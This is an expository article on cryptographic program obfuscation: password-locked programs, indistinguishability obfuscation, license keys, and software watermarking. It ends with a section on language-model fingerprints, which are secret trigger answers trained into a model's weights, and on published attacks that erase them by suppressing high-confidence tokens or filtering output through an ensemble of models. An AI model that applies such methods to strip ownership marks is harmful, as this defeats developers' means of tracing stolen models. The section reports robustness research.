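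They proved all this with a random oracle. Wee's construction can also release a message, but only a very short one, whose length grows no faster than the logarithm of the password's length. In *Obfuscating Point Functions with Multibit Output*, Canetti and Dakdouk treat such programs as an unusually strong form of encryption, with the password as the key. Ordinary encryption schemes are guaranteed to be secure only if the key is chosen at random. With these programs, even if the key is weak, learning anything about the message is essentially as hard as finding the key by exhaustive search.

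### Hiding a computation as well

*Obfuscating Compute-and-Compare Programs under LWE* (Wichs and Zirdelis, 2017) extended the method to programs that process the input before comparing it with a secret. A *compute-and-compare program* contains a function f and a target value y, and outputs 1 if f(x) = y and 0 otherwise. A second version outputs a message z when the values match. f can be any efficiently computable function. If f returns x unchanged, the program is a password check. If f picks out certain bits of x, the program tests only those bits, and the obfuscation hides which ones they are. f can even contain a decryption key, so that anyone holding the program can check whether an encrypted message decrypts to y while the encryption stays secure.

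Goyal, Koppula and Waters independently found essentially the same construction in 2017 and called it *lockable obfuscation*. In their version, y is uniformly random and independent of f and z. Wichs and Zirdelis allow other distributions, as long as y is unpredictable enough to someone who knows f and z. The obfuscated program then reveals nothing about f, y or z, apart from things like their size.

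So a holder with no further knowledge can't find any input that the program accepts, and might as well have a program that always outputs 0. Wichs and Zirdelis admit that this seems strange. They answer that other people may know more about y. The program is useful to those people, and the security guarantee applies to everyone else.

The target must be unpredictable, or the method would contradict the 2001 theorem. If f outputs a single bit and y = 1, the compute-and-compare program does exactly what f does, so hiding it would mean hiding an arbitrary program with one-bit outputs.

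In the 2001 counterexample, C and D are both compute-and-compare programs, with random targets α and β respectively, so each can be hidden on its own. But when the attacker holds both, anyone who knows D's function can predict β, because that function contains α and C outputs β when given α.

The security proof relies on the *learning with errors* (LWE) assumption. Linear equations modulo a number q are easy to solve for a secret list of numbers s. If a small random error is added to the right-hand side of each equation, the usual methods fail, because the errors grow as the solver combines equations. The LWE assumption is that the noisy right-hand sides look random to anyone who doesn't know s.

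In the basic scheme, the obfuscator writes each output bit of f as a *branching program*. This is a flow chart in which every step reads one input bit and follows an arrow to one of a few positions in the next column. The obfuscator assigns a matrix A to each position, and two secret matrices S to each step, one for each value of the input bit. For every step and bit value it then publishes a matrix C that satisfies

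A · C ≈ S · A′

for each arrow that leads from a position with matrix A to one with matrix A′. The sign ≈ means "equal up to small errors".

To run the program on x, the holder starts with the first position's matrix and multiplies it by the matrices C for the bits of x. The result is approximately the product of the secret matrices S for those bits, times the matrix of the position where the path ends. The secret matrices mask the end position, so the holder can't read the output bit of f. But the obfuscator chose the end matrices for the output bits so that the ones for y add up to zero. If f(x) = y, the holder's results for all the output bits therefore add up to almost zero, and the program outputs 1. Otherwise the sum is large, and the program outputs 0.

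If y is unpredictable, this relation between the end matrices is undetectable, and they look like independent random matrices. The proof then uses LWE to show that the published matrices C look random too, starting with the last step and working backwards. If y were predictable, the argument would fail at the start. For functions too complex for a branching program, Wichs and Zirdelis use fully homomorphic encryption, which allows computation on encrypted data. The holder computes f in encrypted form, and the obfuscated part only has to decrypt the result and compare it with y.

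Cryptographers had already broken several schemes built on the same kind of matrix encoding. Wichs and Zirdelis use the encoding only in a restricted form whose security follows from LWE, so an attack on their obfuscator would also be an attack on LWE. They call LWE a standard assumption, unlike the poorly understood problems that general-purpose obfuscation depended on in 2017. LWE is closely related to problems about lattices, which are regular grids of points in many dimensions. Some lattice problems have withstood attack better than others. *On AI & Cryptanalysis* (2026) traces the "rise and fall" of HAWK, a signature scheme. A June 2026 paper described a polynomial-time method of recovering HAWK's secret key. HAWK depends on a different problem, lattice isomorphism, so this result doesn't break LWE.

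### The Gauss payload

Malware writers have used password-locked messages. In 2012 the security company Kaspersky discovered Gauss, a spying program related to the earlier Flame malware, and recorded more than 2,500 infections, most in the Middle East. One Gauss module, named Godel, carried an encrypted payload meant to run only on machines with a particular program installed.

The analysts had the complete code, and *The Mystery of the Encrypted Gauss Payload*, on Kaspersky's research site Securelist, explains how it works. On each machine, Gauss lists the folders where Windows looks for programs. It adds the names in the "Program Files" folder that begin with a character beyond "z" in the character table, such as "~" or an Arabic or Hebrew letter. It then joins the entries in pairs, adds a salt to each pair and applies the hash function MD5 about 10,000 times. If the result matches a stored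 value, Gauss hashes the same pair again with a second salt and turns the result into a decryption key. The key is 128 bits long, according to Dark Reading's *Crypto Experts Called On To Crack Cyberspy Tool's Encryption* (2012).

Gauss's scheme closely resembles the construction of Lynn and colleagues, with one hash to recognize the password and another to unlock the message. The password is a pair of names on the victim's computer. Analysts could remove the comparison, but they would still lack the key because Gauss doesn't contain the password.

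Kaspersky tried millions of combinations of known names without success and asked the public for help. Jens Steube, who wrote the password cracker Hashcat, released a tool for testing guesses on graphics cards, as Softpedia reported in *Hashcat Releases Tool for Cracking Encrypted Payload of the Gauss Malware*. Ten years later, Asghar, Nguyen and colleagues (2022) wrote in *Use of Cryptography in Malware Obfuscation* that, to their knowledge, nobody had decrypted the payload. No report of a decryption had appeared by December 2026.

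An analyst can guess the names instead of the key, so the key's length is probably not the main obstacle. With a million candidates for each of the two names, testing all 10^12 pairs would take about 10^16 hash computations, or four months on a machine that does a billion a second. A few hundred such machines could finish within a day. If anyone has tried a search on that scale, it most likely failed because one of the names wasn't on the list. Anyone who could examine the right computer would find the missing name there.

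Gauss hid the contents of its payload, but Kaspersky's analysts still knew where the encrypted sections were, what kind of name would unlock them, and that they were large enough to hold code for attacking industrial control systems. Most encrypted malware hides less. Asghar and colleagues found that it usually carries its own decryption key, which a skilled analyst can extract. They also found that the schemes that are hard to undo all derive the key from the target's environment.

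## A demo version with features switched off

The locked programs in the previous section release a hidden payload to anyone who has the password. Software vendors often want a program that anyone can use but that lacks some features. *Candidate Indistinguishability Obfuscation and Functional Encryption for all circuits* (Garg, Gentry and colleagues, 2013) mentions demos that advertise a product, cheaper versions of it, and copies for a partner the developer only partly trusts.

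Suppose the demo of a photo editor should open and crop pictures but not export them. The developer can block the export command at the interface, which is quick but leaves the export code in the file, where anyone with a debugger can jump past the block. The developer can instead remove the export code, but Garg and colleagues point out that this may take a long time and introduce bugs, and that it isn't always clear which code can stay. They suggest blocking the feature at the interface and then obfuscating the whole program.

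Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO) is enough to make a demo version with features switched off safe. Virtual black-box (VBB) obfuscation, which gives a stronger guarantee, would also make it safe, but no VBB obfuscator works for every program.

### Two programs with the same outputs

To define iO, Barak and colleagues kept the first two requirements for an obfuscator O, on outputs and size, and replaced only the security requirement. For every efficient attacker A there must be a negligible function α such that, for any two circuits C₁ and C₂ of the same size k that give the same output on every input,

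| Pr[A(O(C₁)) = 1] − Pr[A(O(C₂)) = 1] | ≤ α(k).

Indistinguishability obfuscation requires only that an attacker can't tell which of two equivalent programs was obfuscated. For example, one program might compute x² − 1 as x·x − 1 and another as (x + 1)(x − 1). If the two circuits are the same size, an attacker who holds the obfuscated version of one can't tell which formula the programmer used. The definition doesn't compare the attacker with a simulator or anyone else who has only black-box access.

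The unobfuscatable program of 2001 doesn't rule out iO. An attacker can extract the same secrets from every program with the same outputs as this one, so extracting them doesn't help tell two such programs apart.

If running time doesn't matter, an indistinguishability obfuscator can take a circuit C, go through all circuits of the same size in dictionary order, and output the first one that agrees with C on every input. The obfuscator outputs the same circuit for any two equivalent circuits of equal size, so the difference above is exactly zero.

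This procedure is far too slow to use. A circuit described in 1,000 bits may have nearly 2^1000 others ahead of it in dictionary order, and testing a single candidate on every 64-bit input can take 2^64 evaluations, or about 1.8 × 10^19. Barak and colleagues saw in it only "very slight" hope that an efficient version might exist. If P equaled NP, a computer could find the first equivalent circuit quickly, but one-way functions wouldn't exist. An efficient iO obfuscator therefore doesn't imply that one-way functions exist, as an efficient VBB obfuscator would, and most uses of iO have to assume one-way functions separately.

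For some simple kinds of program, iO is easy even in limited time. The insurer's premium formula from the first section is determined by three numbers, 200, 4 and 150. An obfuscator can work these out from any program that computes the formula, however convoluted, and print the formula in a standard layout. Garg and colleagues note that any such standard, or *canonical*, form satisfies the definition, and that iO doesn't have to hide anything about a program already in its canonical form.

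It was therefore far from obvious that iO would be useful. Oded Goldreich, who co-wrote the 2001 paper, said in a comment on the work of Garg and colleagues that he had been very skeptical about applications. He had seen iO mainly as something related to obfuscation that the paper didn't rule out.

### The best possible obfuscation

Goldwasser and Rothblum showed in 2007 that an efficient indistinguishability obfuscator is a *best-possible* obfuscator, so its output hides as much about a program as any equivalent program of a certain size does. Barak and colleagues give a short proof of a closely related statement.

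Suppose someone has a very good obfuscator B, which turns any circuit of size k into one of size q(k). A vendor who has only an iO obfuscator O takes a circuit C of size k and adds useless gates, such as pairs of NOT gates that cancel out, until it has size q(k). The padded circuit, C⁺, now has the same size and outputs as B(C). By the definition of iO, no efficient attacker can distinguish O(C⁺) from O(B(C)).

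Anyone who holds B(C), the wonderful obfuscator's output, can compute O(B(C)), because O is public and efficient. So, up to a negligible difference, whatever an attacker can learn from the vendor's version, O(C⁺), they could also learn from B(C) by first applying O to it.

The padding is necessary because iO's guarantee covers only pairs of circuits of equal size, and B(C) will usually be larger than C. If B turns 1,000 gates into a million, the vendor has to add 999,000 gates before applying O. The vendor needs to know only how large B's output could be, not how B works or whether anybody has invented it yet. The proof fails for the dictionary-order obfuscator, because the holder of B(C) couldn't feasibly run that obfuscator.

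If any obfuscator can produce a VBB-secure version of the password check, then iO can too, provided the program is padded enough first. The vendor could then write a naive program that compares the input with a password stored in plain text, pad it and apply iO. The result would hide the password as well as the specially designed constructions do.

The best possible obfuscation may still hide little. Every working version of the 2001 program reveals its secret, so an iO version does too. The argument also doesn't tell a vendor what the best obfuscation of a photo editor would hide. To show that it hides a particular secret, the vendor needs to find a second program that has the same outputs and plainly doesn't contain that secret.

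### Why the blocked feature stays blocked

The demo could be built in two ways. The *blocked* program is the full photo editor with the export command disabled at the interface. The *stripped* program is the same editor with the export code removed and the rest padded to the original size. Both respond to the export command with "not available in the demo" and handle every other command identically. Because the two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, iO makes their obfuscations indistinguishable.

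Suppose an attacker could get a working exporter out of the obfuscated blocked program one time in ten. We can build a test that gives the attacker an obfuscated program, runs whatever they produce on a few pictures, and outputs 1 if it exports them correctly. The test outputs 1 a tenth of the time on the blocked program. By the definition of iO, it must do so almost as often on the stripped program, which has no export code. The attacker can therefore write an exporter without the vendor's export code.

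This covers every efficient attack, including reading the code, watching it run in a debugger and overwriting instructions to try to disable the block. The same attack on an obfuscated stripped program would produce a working exporter almost as often, so the attack can't work by switching on the vendor's exporter.

The developer never has to write the stripped program, because it appears only in the proof. This saves the work of cutting the code out and avoids the bugs that cutting can introduce. Usually the developer doesn't have to pad anything either, because the stripped program is the smaller one and its padding is added only in the proof.

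The argument applies only if the block is complete. If the developer forgets a keyboard shortcut that still opens the exporter, the two programs give different outputs when somebody presses it.

### Adding a license key

Many vendors would rather ship one program and let customers unlock the switched-off features by paying for a license key. Suppose the photo editor compares the key that a user enters with a secret n-bit key s and exports the picture if they match. This program and the stripped program now give different outputs whenever somebody enters s. The definition of iO gives no direct guarantee about programs that differ on even one input.

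A small change to the program repairs the argument. It uses a *pseudorandom generator* G, a public function that stretches a random n-bit string into a 2n-bit string that no efficient test can distinguish from a truly random one. Cryptographers can build such a generator from any one-way function. The vendor picks a random n-bit key s, computes y = G(s) and stores y in the program instead of s. When a user enters a key, the program applies G to it and exports the picture only if the result equals y. The vendor then obfuscates the whole program with iO.

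To see that somebody without the key gains nothing from the export code, imagine giving an attacker one of three obfuscated programs.

| Program before obfuscation | Keys that unlock export | Why the attacker can't tell it from the program above |
|---|---|---|
| Export code locked with y = G(s) | s | |
| Export code locked with a truly random y | almost certainly none | outputs of G look random |
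| Export code removed, with padding | none | the outputs are the same, so iO applies |

The step from the first program to the second relies on the generator. To test whether a 2n-bit string came from G, someone could put it into the photo editor as y, obfuscate the editor and give it to the attacker. If the attacker could tell the first two programs apart, the test would succeed against G. This argument requires that the vendor use s nowhere else in the program.

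The step from the second program to the third uses the same counting argument as the hashed password check. There are only 2^n keys for 2^(2n) possible strings, so a random y has a matching key with probability at most 2^(−n). If no key matches, no input reaches the export code, so the program has the same outputs as the stripped one. G must lengthen its input because if it mapped n-bit strings one-to-one onto n-bit strings, every y would have a key.

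So an attacker without the key can't distinguish the program the vendor ships from one without any export code. The proof replaces the lock with one that has no key, although the vendor never ships such a lock. Garg and colleagues use a similar step to build witness encryption, which encrypts a message so that anyone with a solution to a given puzzle can read it. They obfuscate a program that outputs a secret bit if its input solves the puzzle, and an error message otherwise. If the puzzle has no solution, the programs for 0 and 1 both output the error message on every input, so iO makes them indistinguishable. In the photo editor, the puzzle is to find a key that G turns into y.

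The vendor can also issue a different key to each of 1,000 customers by storing 1,000 values of y. The proof then replaces those values with random strings one at a time. Each key has to be random and too long to guess. A 25-character key drawn from a 32-symbol alphabet has 125 bits, which is enough.

Encrypting the export code under the license key, much as Lynn and colleagues encrypt a message under a password, would achieve a good deal of this without iO. But a paying customer could then decrypt the code and read it. With the iO version, the customer can export pictures but still has only an obfuscated program, which hides the vendor's method as well as any program of its size could. Encryption also leaves a visible block of encrypted data, whereas the iO version conceals from people without a key that there is an exporter in the file at all. (The vendor's advertising may tell them anyway.)

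### Programs that differ where nobody can look

iO does give an indirect guarantee about some programs with different outputs. Boyle, Chung and Pass, in *On Extractability Obfuscation*, proved that if two programs differ on only a few inputs, and nobody can feasibly find one of these inputs even from the unobfuscated code, then iO already makes their obfuscations indistinguishable. "A few" means at most polynomially many.

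The proof is a binary search. Suppose two programs differ on a single unknown 128-bit input, and some attacker can tell their obfuscations apart. The search builds a third program that behaves like the first on the lower half of all inputs and like the second on the upper half. Because the original programs differ on only one input, the third has the same outputs as one of them. iO prevents the attacker from telling the obfuscations of those two matching programs apart, so it must be able to tell the third program's obfuscation from that of the other original. Running the attacker many times on both pairs shows which pair it can distinguish, and therefore which half contains the unknown input. Repeating this on the remaining half finds the input after 128 rounds.

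When the programs differ on several inputs, each step of the search may split the attacker's advantage between the two halves. The differing inputs are split too, so at least one half keeps about the same advantage per differing input, and Boyle and colleagues use this to continue the search. If the programs differ on exponentially many inputs, the advantage per differing input may be too small to detect from the start, and the method fails.

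Their theorem covers a program that displays one fixed message when given the right key, provided it stores the key in a form that can't feasibly be reversed, but not the photo editor, where the right key changes the output for every picture. If a picture takes up a million bits, the locked and stripped programs differ on up to 2^1,000,000 inputs. The version with the pseudorandom generator works for the photo editor because, after the swap, the two programs give the same output on every input.

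Some locks don't allow such a swap. Suppose the vendor wants to issue licenses to new customers indefinitely without changing the program. Each license could be a file with the customer's name and the vendor's digital signature, and the program would contain only the public key for checking signatures. Only the vendor can feasibly produce a valid license, but with an ordinary signature scheme a valid signature exists for every name. Some inputs therefore unlock the export code, and on those inputs the programs with and without it have different outputs.

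*Differing-inputs obfuscation*, which Barak and colleagues proposed together with iO, would cover this case. Suppose somebody picks two programs C₀ and C₁ at random from some distribution, perhaps with some side information, and no efficient attacker who sees all of this can find an input x with C₀(x) ≠ C₁(x), except with negligible probability. The definition then requires that no efficient attacker with the same side information can distinguish O(C₀) from O(C₁). Two programs with identical outputs have no differing inputs to find, so this guarantee includes iO, but it is weaker than VBB security. Boyle and colleagues call it extractability obfuscation, because anyone who can tell the obfuscations apart can also extract a differing input.

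For the signed licenses, C₁ would be the program that checks signatures and C₀ the stripped program. An input on which they differ contains a valid license, which only the vendor can produce. A differing-inputs obfuscator would therefore hide the export code without any special lock.

### The case against differing-inputs obfuscation

In 2014, Garg, Gentry and colleagues gave evidence in *On the Implausibility of Differing-Inputs Obfuscation and Extractable Witness Encryption* that no obfuscator can do this in general. They built their counterexample from two programs much like the license checker. Both contain the same public key for checking signatures. One outputs 1 if its input is a message with a valid signature, and 0 otherwise. The other always outputs 0. Finding an input on which they differ requires forging a signature.

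The attacker also receives, as side information, an obfuscated helper program that contains the secret signing key. The helper takes the code of any program P up to a certain size, signs a hash of it, runs P on the hash and the signature, and returns P's one-bit answer. To find out which of the two programs they have, the attacker feeds the obfuscated version to the helper. The answer is 1 if the program is the one that checks signatures and 0 if it is the one that always outputs 0. This works against any obfuscator, as long as the helper accepts programs of the size that the obfuscator produces.

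For this to count against differing-inputs obfuscation, the helper must not reveal a valid signature. Each run reveals one bit that may depend on a signature. If the helper always signed the same message, an attacker could write 512 programs, each returning a different bit of its input, and assemble the 512-bit signature. Because the helper signs a hash of the program instead, each new program leads to a different message and signature, and the attacker gets only one bit of each, too little to reconstruct any of them. Garg and colleagues show that black-box access to the helper therefore doesn't let anyone recover a signature. They conjecture that some obfuscated form of the helper protects signatures equally well from someone who holds its code.

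If this conjecture is true, general-purpose differing-inputs obfuscation with side information doesn't exist. The 2001 impossibility result was proved, whereas this one depends on a conjecture that could be false. Refuting the conjecture for a particular obfuscator and signature scheme would require extracting a valid signature from the helper, and anyone could check that signature. Nobody knew how to do this for the obfuscators proposed at the time. If general differing-inputs obfuscation does exist, such an attack must exist against every way of obfuscating the helper, which seems less likely than the conjecture being true.

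In a narrower version, called *public-coin*, the attacker gets all the random choices used to pick the programs and the side information, so nobody can hide a signing key there. Even so, Boyle and Pass show in *Limits of Extractability Assumptions with Distributional Auxiliary Input* that if certain hash functions exist, then either some *extractable one-way functions* with side information don't exist, or public-coin differing-inputs obfuscation doesn't exist for programs that take inputs of any length. A one-way function is extractable if anyone who produces an output must also be able to produce an input that leads to it.

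The photo-editor vendor has no reason to publish a helper that contains the signing key. Garg and colleagues accept that differing-inputs obfuscation, and even VBB obfuscation, may be possible for particular programs with particular side information. Each use would then need its own assumption and an argument for why that assumption is plausible. The lock with the pseudorandom generator needs only iO and a one-way function, so a vendor who can manage with a fixed list of keys should prefer it.

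### What the demo still gives away

iO guarantees that the demo is as safe as the stripped program, which may not be very safe. Consider a translation program whose demo version translates at most 100 words at a time. A user can cut a long document into pieces and translate them one after another. The word limit blocks an input, but the ability behind it remains in the demo for everyone to use. Similarly, if a photo editor shows the finished picture on the screen at full resolution, the user can take a screenshot, and the missing export command is a minor inconvenience.

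The feature must also be separable from the rest of the program, as export code usually is, for the stripped version to be of any use. Sometimes every program of about the same size that provides the permitted features must contain most of what the vendor wants to withhold, and then iO can't hide it. This may well be true of a chatbot that refuses some requests, since the model may use the same knowledge for the answers it gives and the ones it withholds.

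Garg and colleagues add a caveat about the features that remain in the demo. A company that has spent millions of dollars and hundreds of person-years on a program might expect releasing an obfuscated copy to be no worse than letting customers run the program on the company's server. But if the program is learnable, as the insurer's premium formula is, even its original, readable code could count as a valid obfuscation. Garg and colleagues consider it an open problem to define a meaningful kind of obfuscation for learnable programs.

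The obfuscated demo is at least as large as an obfuscated full version would be, because the blocked program still contains all the full version's code. It is also as slow, because a circuit evaluates all its gates on every input. The holder can use the demo's size to put a rough upper limit on how much code the vendor might have hidden. None of this matters in practice yet, because nobody can run iO on a program like a photo editor. Vitalik Buterin (2026), in *Obfuscation*, calls the running time of the schemes with reasonable security assumptions "galactic". The faster scheme he describes in *Obfuscation (Part II)* (2026) relies on less tested assumptions and is still infeasible.

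Even a perfect obfuscator would not stop copying. If one customer posts a license key on the internet, everyone whose program accepts that key can export pictures. If the vendor locks each customer's program with a different key, a customer can still post the program along with its key. The export code is provably protected only from people who have no key.

The program also can't limit how often somebody uses it. Buterin notes that an obfuscated program can't prevent its holder from copying it, which rules out anything that depends on a reliable memory of past events. Suppose the demo allows ten free exports and keeps an encrypted count of them. The user can save a copy of the program and its data, use up the ten exports, and then go back to the saved copy. A 30-day trial has a similar weakness, because the program gets the date from a computer that the user controls. To enforce either limit,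 the vendor needs something outside the program, such as a server that keeps the count.

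## A secret key and a buyer's mark in every copy

Obfuscation can't stop customers from copying a program, but a vendor could hide a different mark in each copy to find out whose copy leaked online. The vendor might also want the same secret key in every copy, for example to let customers of the photo editor encrypt their pictures before sending them to support. Indistinguishability obfuscation (iO), which makes equal-sized programs with identical outputs impossible to tell apart, can protect the key if the vendor picks a suitable encryption scheme. However, iO also removes any mark that doesn't change the program's outputs.

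### Choosing a scheme that can be published

The support department could start with the encryption from the 2001 proof, which turns a message m into the pair

(r, F_K(r) ⊕ m).

Here r is a random string and F_K is a pseudorandom function. The department decrypts by using its secret key K to compute F_K(r).

Suppose the vendor puts a program for this encryption in every copy of the photo editor, and the user supplies both r and m. An attacker who intercepts the pair (r, 1101) can run the program on the same r and the message 0000. If the program returns 1011, then F_K(r) = 1011 and the intercepted message was 1101 ⊕ 1011 = 0110. The attacker can read every message this way without learning K. No obfuscator can prevent this, because the attacker only runs the program on inputs that it accepts from any user. Some secure schemes are worse, such as the contrived ones from 2001, because any implementation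 of them reveals K itself.

In 2013 Amit Sahai and Brent Waters designed a scheme that survives publication. It adds a pseudorandom generator G, which stretches the n-bit string r to 2n bits, and the encryption program becomes

P(m, r) = (G(r), F_K(G(r)) ⊕ m).

The department decrypts as before, using the first part of the pair as the input to F_K. An attacker who intercepts a pair (t, c) now needs F_K(t). To get it from the program, they would have to find an r with G(r) = t, which is infeasible, so queries no longer help. The vendor obfuscates P with iO and publishes the result, so Sahai and Waters had to show that the obfuscated code doesn't help the attacker either, even though K is in it.

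### Punctured programs

Their proof needs a pseudorandom function F whose key K can be *punctured*. For any input t\*, the owner of K can compute a punctured key that gives F_K(t) for every t except t\*. Even someone who holds the punctured key can't distinguish F_K(t\*) from a random string.

A construction that Goldreich, Goldwasser and Micali published in the 1980s has this property. It arranges strings in a tree with K at the top. A generator stretches K to twice its length, and the two halves become the strings below it on the left and right. We repeat this with each new string down the tree. To compute F_K(t), we start at K, go left for each 0 in t and right for each 1, and output the string we reach.

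With three-bit inputs, the tree has eight outputs. To puncture the key at 101, the owner gives out the strings at positions 0, 11 and 100. The string at 0 yields the outputs for 000 to 011, the string at 11 yields the outputs for 110 and 111, and the string at 100 is the output for 100. The owner keeps the strings on the path to 101 secret. For 256-bit inputs, a punctured key consists of 256 strings, one for each level.

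In the standard test of security, an attacker who holds the obfuscated program picks two messages and receives an encryption of one of them, m. The encryption is (t\*, F_K(t\*) ⊕ m), where t\* = G(r\*) for a random r\*. The scheme is secure if the attacker can't identify the encrypted message noticeably more than half the time. The proof changes this test in three steps, described here with n = 128.

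1. Replace t\* with a truly random 256-bit string. The attacker can't notice, because outputs of G look random and nothing else in the test depends on r\*. G has at most 2^128 outputs among the 2^256 possible strings, so t\* is now almost certainly not one of them.
2. Replace K in the program with the key punctured at t\*. The program evaluates F_K only on outputs of G, so no input makes it use the missing value. The two programs have the same outputs, and iO hides the change.
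3. Replace F_K(t\*) in the encrypted message with a truly random string. The attacker has only the punctured key and can't tell the difference.

After the third step, a random string that appears nowhere else masks the message, so the attacker can only guess. No step changed the attacker's success rate by more than a negligible amount, so in the real test the attacker does hardly any better than guessing.

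The steps don't work in another order. If we punctured the key first, t\* would still equal G(r\*), so the original and punctured programs would give different outputs on input r\*. Then iO wouldn't guarantee that the change stays hidden.

The program in the customers' copies contains all of K. The vendor never punctures the key, so nobody has to know in advance which t\* an attacker will want to decrypt. However, the vendor must pad the program before obfuscating it, because a 128-bit key takes up 16 bytes and the punctured key takes up 4,096.

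This scheme isn't needed for sending pictures to a support department, since ordinary public-key encryption has done that job since the 1970s with encryption programs that run far faster. Sahai and Waters carried out Diffie and Hellman's original plan for one scheme, putting the secret key inside a scrambled encryption program, and proved that the messages stay secret. Their proof doesn't rule out that some bits of K leak, as long as those bits don't help anyone decrypt.

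### Programs that decrypt

Alice gives her assistant Bob a program that shows him only her messages about travel, so the program has to contain a key that decrypts her messages. In Garg and colleagues' solution, each sender encrypts the message twice, under two different public keys of Alice's, and attaches a proof that both encryptions contain the same message. Bob's program checks the proof, decrypts the first encryption and displays the message if the subject line is "travel".

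Alice could instead have given Bob a program that contains only her other secret key and decrypts the second encryption. Whenever the attached proof is valid, both encryptions contain the same message, so the two programs have the same outputs and Bob can't tell which key he has. The security argument uses this to remove one key from the program, change the message encrypted under that key, and then do the same with the other key.

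So Bob can't distinguish two messages, such as two letters from Alice's doctor, if all his programs give the same output on both. This holds however many programs Alice gives him, which answers Goldwasser and Kalai's worry about his having two. But Alice's correspondents have to use this double encryption from the start. They also need an unusually strict proof system, in which no false statement has a valid proof, apart from a single exception introduced in the security argument.

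### Marks that leave the outputs alone

To trace pirated copies, the vendor wants to embed a buyer's number m in a program C. In 2001 Barak and colleagues defined a *software watermarking scheme* as two algorithms that share a secret key W. Mark embeds m in C, and Extract reads m from the marked program.

The marked program must give the same output as C on every input and be at most polynomially larger. Extract must recover m from it. Given any program chosen without knowledge of W, Extract must almost always report that there is no mark, since otherwise the vendor could accuse innocent people. Finally, the mark must be hard to remove. For every efficient attacker A there must be an efficient simulator S such that, for every C and m,

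The probability that A, given the marked program, outputs an equivalent of C from which Extract doesn't get m exceeds the probability that S, with queries to C, outputs an equivalent of C by at most a negligible amount.

The right-hand side allows for learnable functions. Anyone can rewrite the insurer's premium formula after three queries, and the new program will have no mark, so the definition can't reasonably require a mark to survive in that case. The definition is also lenient in a way that Barak and colleagues admit is probably a fault. If a pirate gets rid of the mark by changing the program's output on a single input, the definition doesn't count it as removing the mark, although most users of the pirated copy would never notice the change.

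Even so, Barak and colleagues proved that no scheme meets the definition if one-way functions exist, and that no efficient scheme meets it whether or not they exist. Their proof uses the program from their main theorem. A pirate can rebuild that program's original source from any working version, including a marked one, and Extract almost certainly finds no mark in the original. Someone who can only query the program can't write any equivalent, because an equivalent would let them extract a secret that they can't learn from queries.

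### How obfuscation removes them

A vendor of photo editors could again object that the 2001 program is contrived, so Barak and colleagues weakened the removal requirement as far as they could. For each efficient pirate, there only has to be some program and some mark for which the pirate has a non-negligible probability of failing to remove the mark. They proved that even this *occasional* watermarking and an efficient iO obfuscator can't both exist, provided that the size of a marked program depends only on the sizes of C, m and W.

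The pirate obfuscates the marked program M and distributes the result, O(M). Let C⁺ be the original, unmarked program, padded to the size of M. C⁺ and M have the same size and outputs, so no efficient test can distinguish O(C⁺) from O(M).

Suppose the vendor could still read the buyer's number in one out of ten obfuscated copies of M. Extract would almost never output that number when run on O(C⁺), because C⁺ contains no mark and was made without W. Extract would then distinguish O(M) from O(C⁺) a tenth of the time, which iO rules out. So the vendor can find the mark in at most a negligible fraction of obfuscated copies.

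The pirate doesn't need W, the original program, or any knowledge of where the mark is in the code. If the vendor marks a program and then obfuscates it with iO, the obfuscation destroys the mark. Marking the program after obfuscation doesn't help, because the pirate can obfuscate it again. For now, neither pirates nor vendors can run iO on a photo editor, so a mark may survive in practice. But the vendor can't have both iO and a guarantee that such a mark will last. iO conceals anything that has no effect on a program's outputs, which is why it protected the blocked export code in the demo and why it destroys a mark of this kind.

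### Marks that change a few outputs

Barak and colleagues noticed that their proof fails if the marked program may differ slightly from the original. They suggested changing the output on one random input and using an obfuscator to hide the change. The vendor could then check a suspected copy by running it on that input. But if the pirate offers the program only through a server, the first test reveals the input to the pirate, who can record it and correct the output.

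According to Nishimaki, schemes for particular cryptographic functions were for years secure only against pirates who altered the program only in certain ways. In 2016 Cohen, Holmgren and colleagues presented, in *Watermarking Cryptographic Capabilities*, the first scheme that withstands any efficient method of removal. It marks pseudorandom functions and relies on iO, which also removes exact marks.

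In simplified form, their marked program computes F_K correctly except on a hidden set of inputs, where it returns special values. The set must be large enough to supply a new input for each test, but so sparse that users never run into it, and its members must be impossible to tell from ordinary inputs. The outputs of a generator that stretches 128 bits to 256 meet these requirements, because they look random and make up at most one in 2^128 of all 256-bit strings.

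To remove the mark, a pirate has to change the program's answers on the test inputs. The pirate can't recognize those inputs, so any change that spoils most of the answers on them also spoils most of the program's ordinary answers. Cohen and colleagues prove that the pirate can't produce an unmarked program that computes the function correctly on even a small fraction of its inputs.

This works well for a pseudorandom function because a special value doesn't stand out among outputs that all look random. In a photo editor, the test input would have to look like a picture somebody might want to export, and the special output would have to look like a properly exported picture.

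Later researchers extended the method mainly to other cryptographic programs. In *Watermarking Public-Key Cryptographic Primitives*, Goyal, Kim and colleagues (2019) marked the keys that sign or decrypt messages without relying on iO. They further relaxed the condition on outputs, so that a marked signing key has to produce valid signatures but not the same ones as the original key, which leaves room for a mark in the signature. In *Composability in Watermarking Schemes*, Liu and Zhandry (2024) observed that provably secure marks still seemed limited to cryptographic operations, each with its own special construction. A vendor of ordinary software therefore has no provably secure scheme to use. Liu and Zhandry asked whether marked components could be combined into larger marked systems.

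### Fingerprints in model weights

Developers who publish a language model's weights, or fear that someone will steal them, have tried something similar without proofs. They train the model to give a particular answer to a secret question, and call the pair a *fingerprint*. If a company later offers a model over the internet that the developer suspects is a copy, the developer asks the secret question and checks for that answer.

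The most thorough test is *Are Robust LLM Fingerprints Adversarially Robust?* (Nasery, Contente and colleagues, 2025), which attacks ten published schemes from the position of a company that holds the weights and knows the fingerprinting method, but not the secret questions. A few of the schemes look for peculiar answers that the model already gives instead of training it to give new ones. The attacks made every fingerprint check fail for eight of the schemes, 94% for another and 65% for the last, while leaving the models nearly as useful.

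The attacks work because fingerprints stand out. A model is far more confident about an answer it has memorized than about an ordinary one, so the company can block the most likely next word whenever the model's confidence is unusually high. Against one well-known scheme, this defeated every check and reduced the model's usefulness by less than 5%. Developers can't easily fix the problem by training the answer in less firmly, because the model then forgets it more easily during later training. Other schemes use questions that look like gibberish, which a small language model can filter out. The provable marks for pseudorandom functions avoid both weaknesses, because neither their test inputs nor the answers look unusual.

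A company with access to other good models can use an even simpler method. In *Inhibitory Attacks on Backdoor-based Fingerprinting for Large Language Models*, Fu, Peng and colleagues (2026) ran a fingerprinted model together with two others and generally kept only next words that were likely in at least two of the three. The secret answer was likely in only one model, so it disappeared every time, for all three kinds of fingerprint they tested. The combined system did at least as well on standard benchmarks as its best member. Choosing among the models' complete answers instead suppressed an average of 78% to 100% of fingerprints, depending on the kind.

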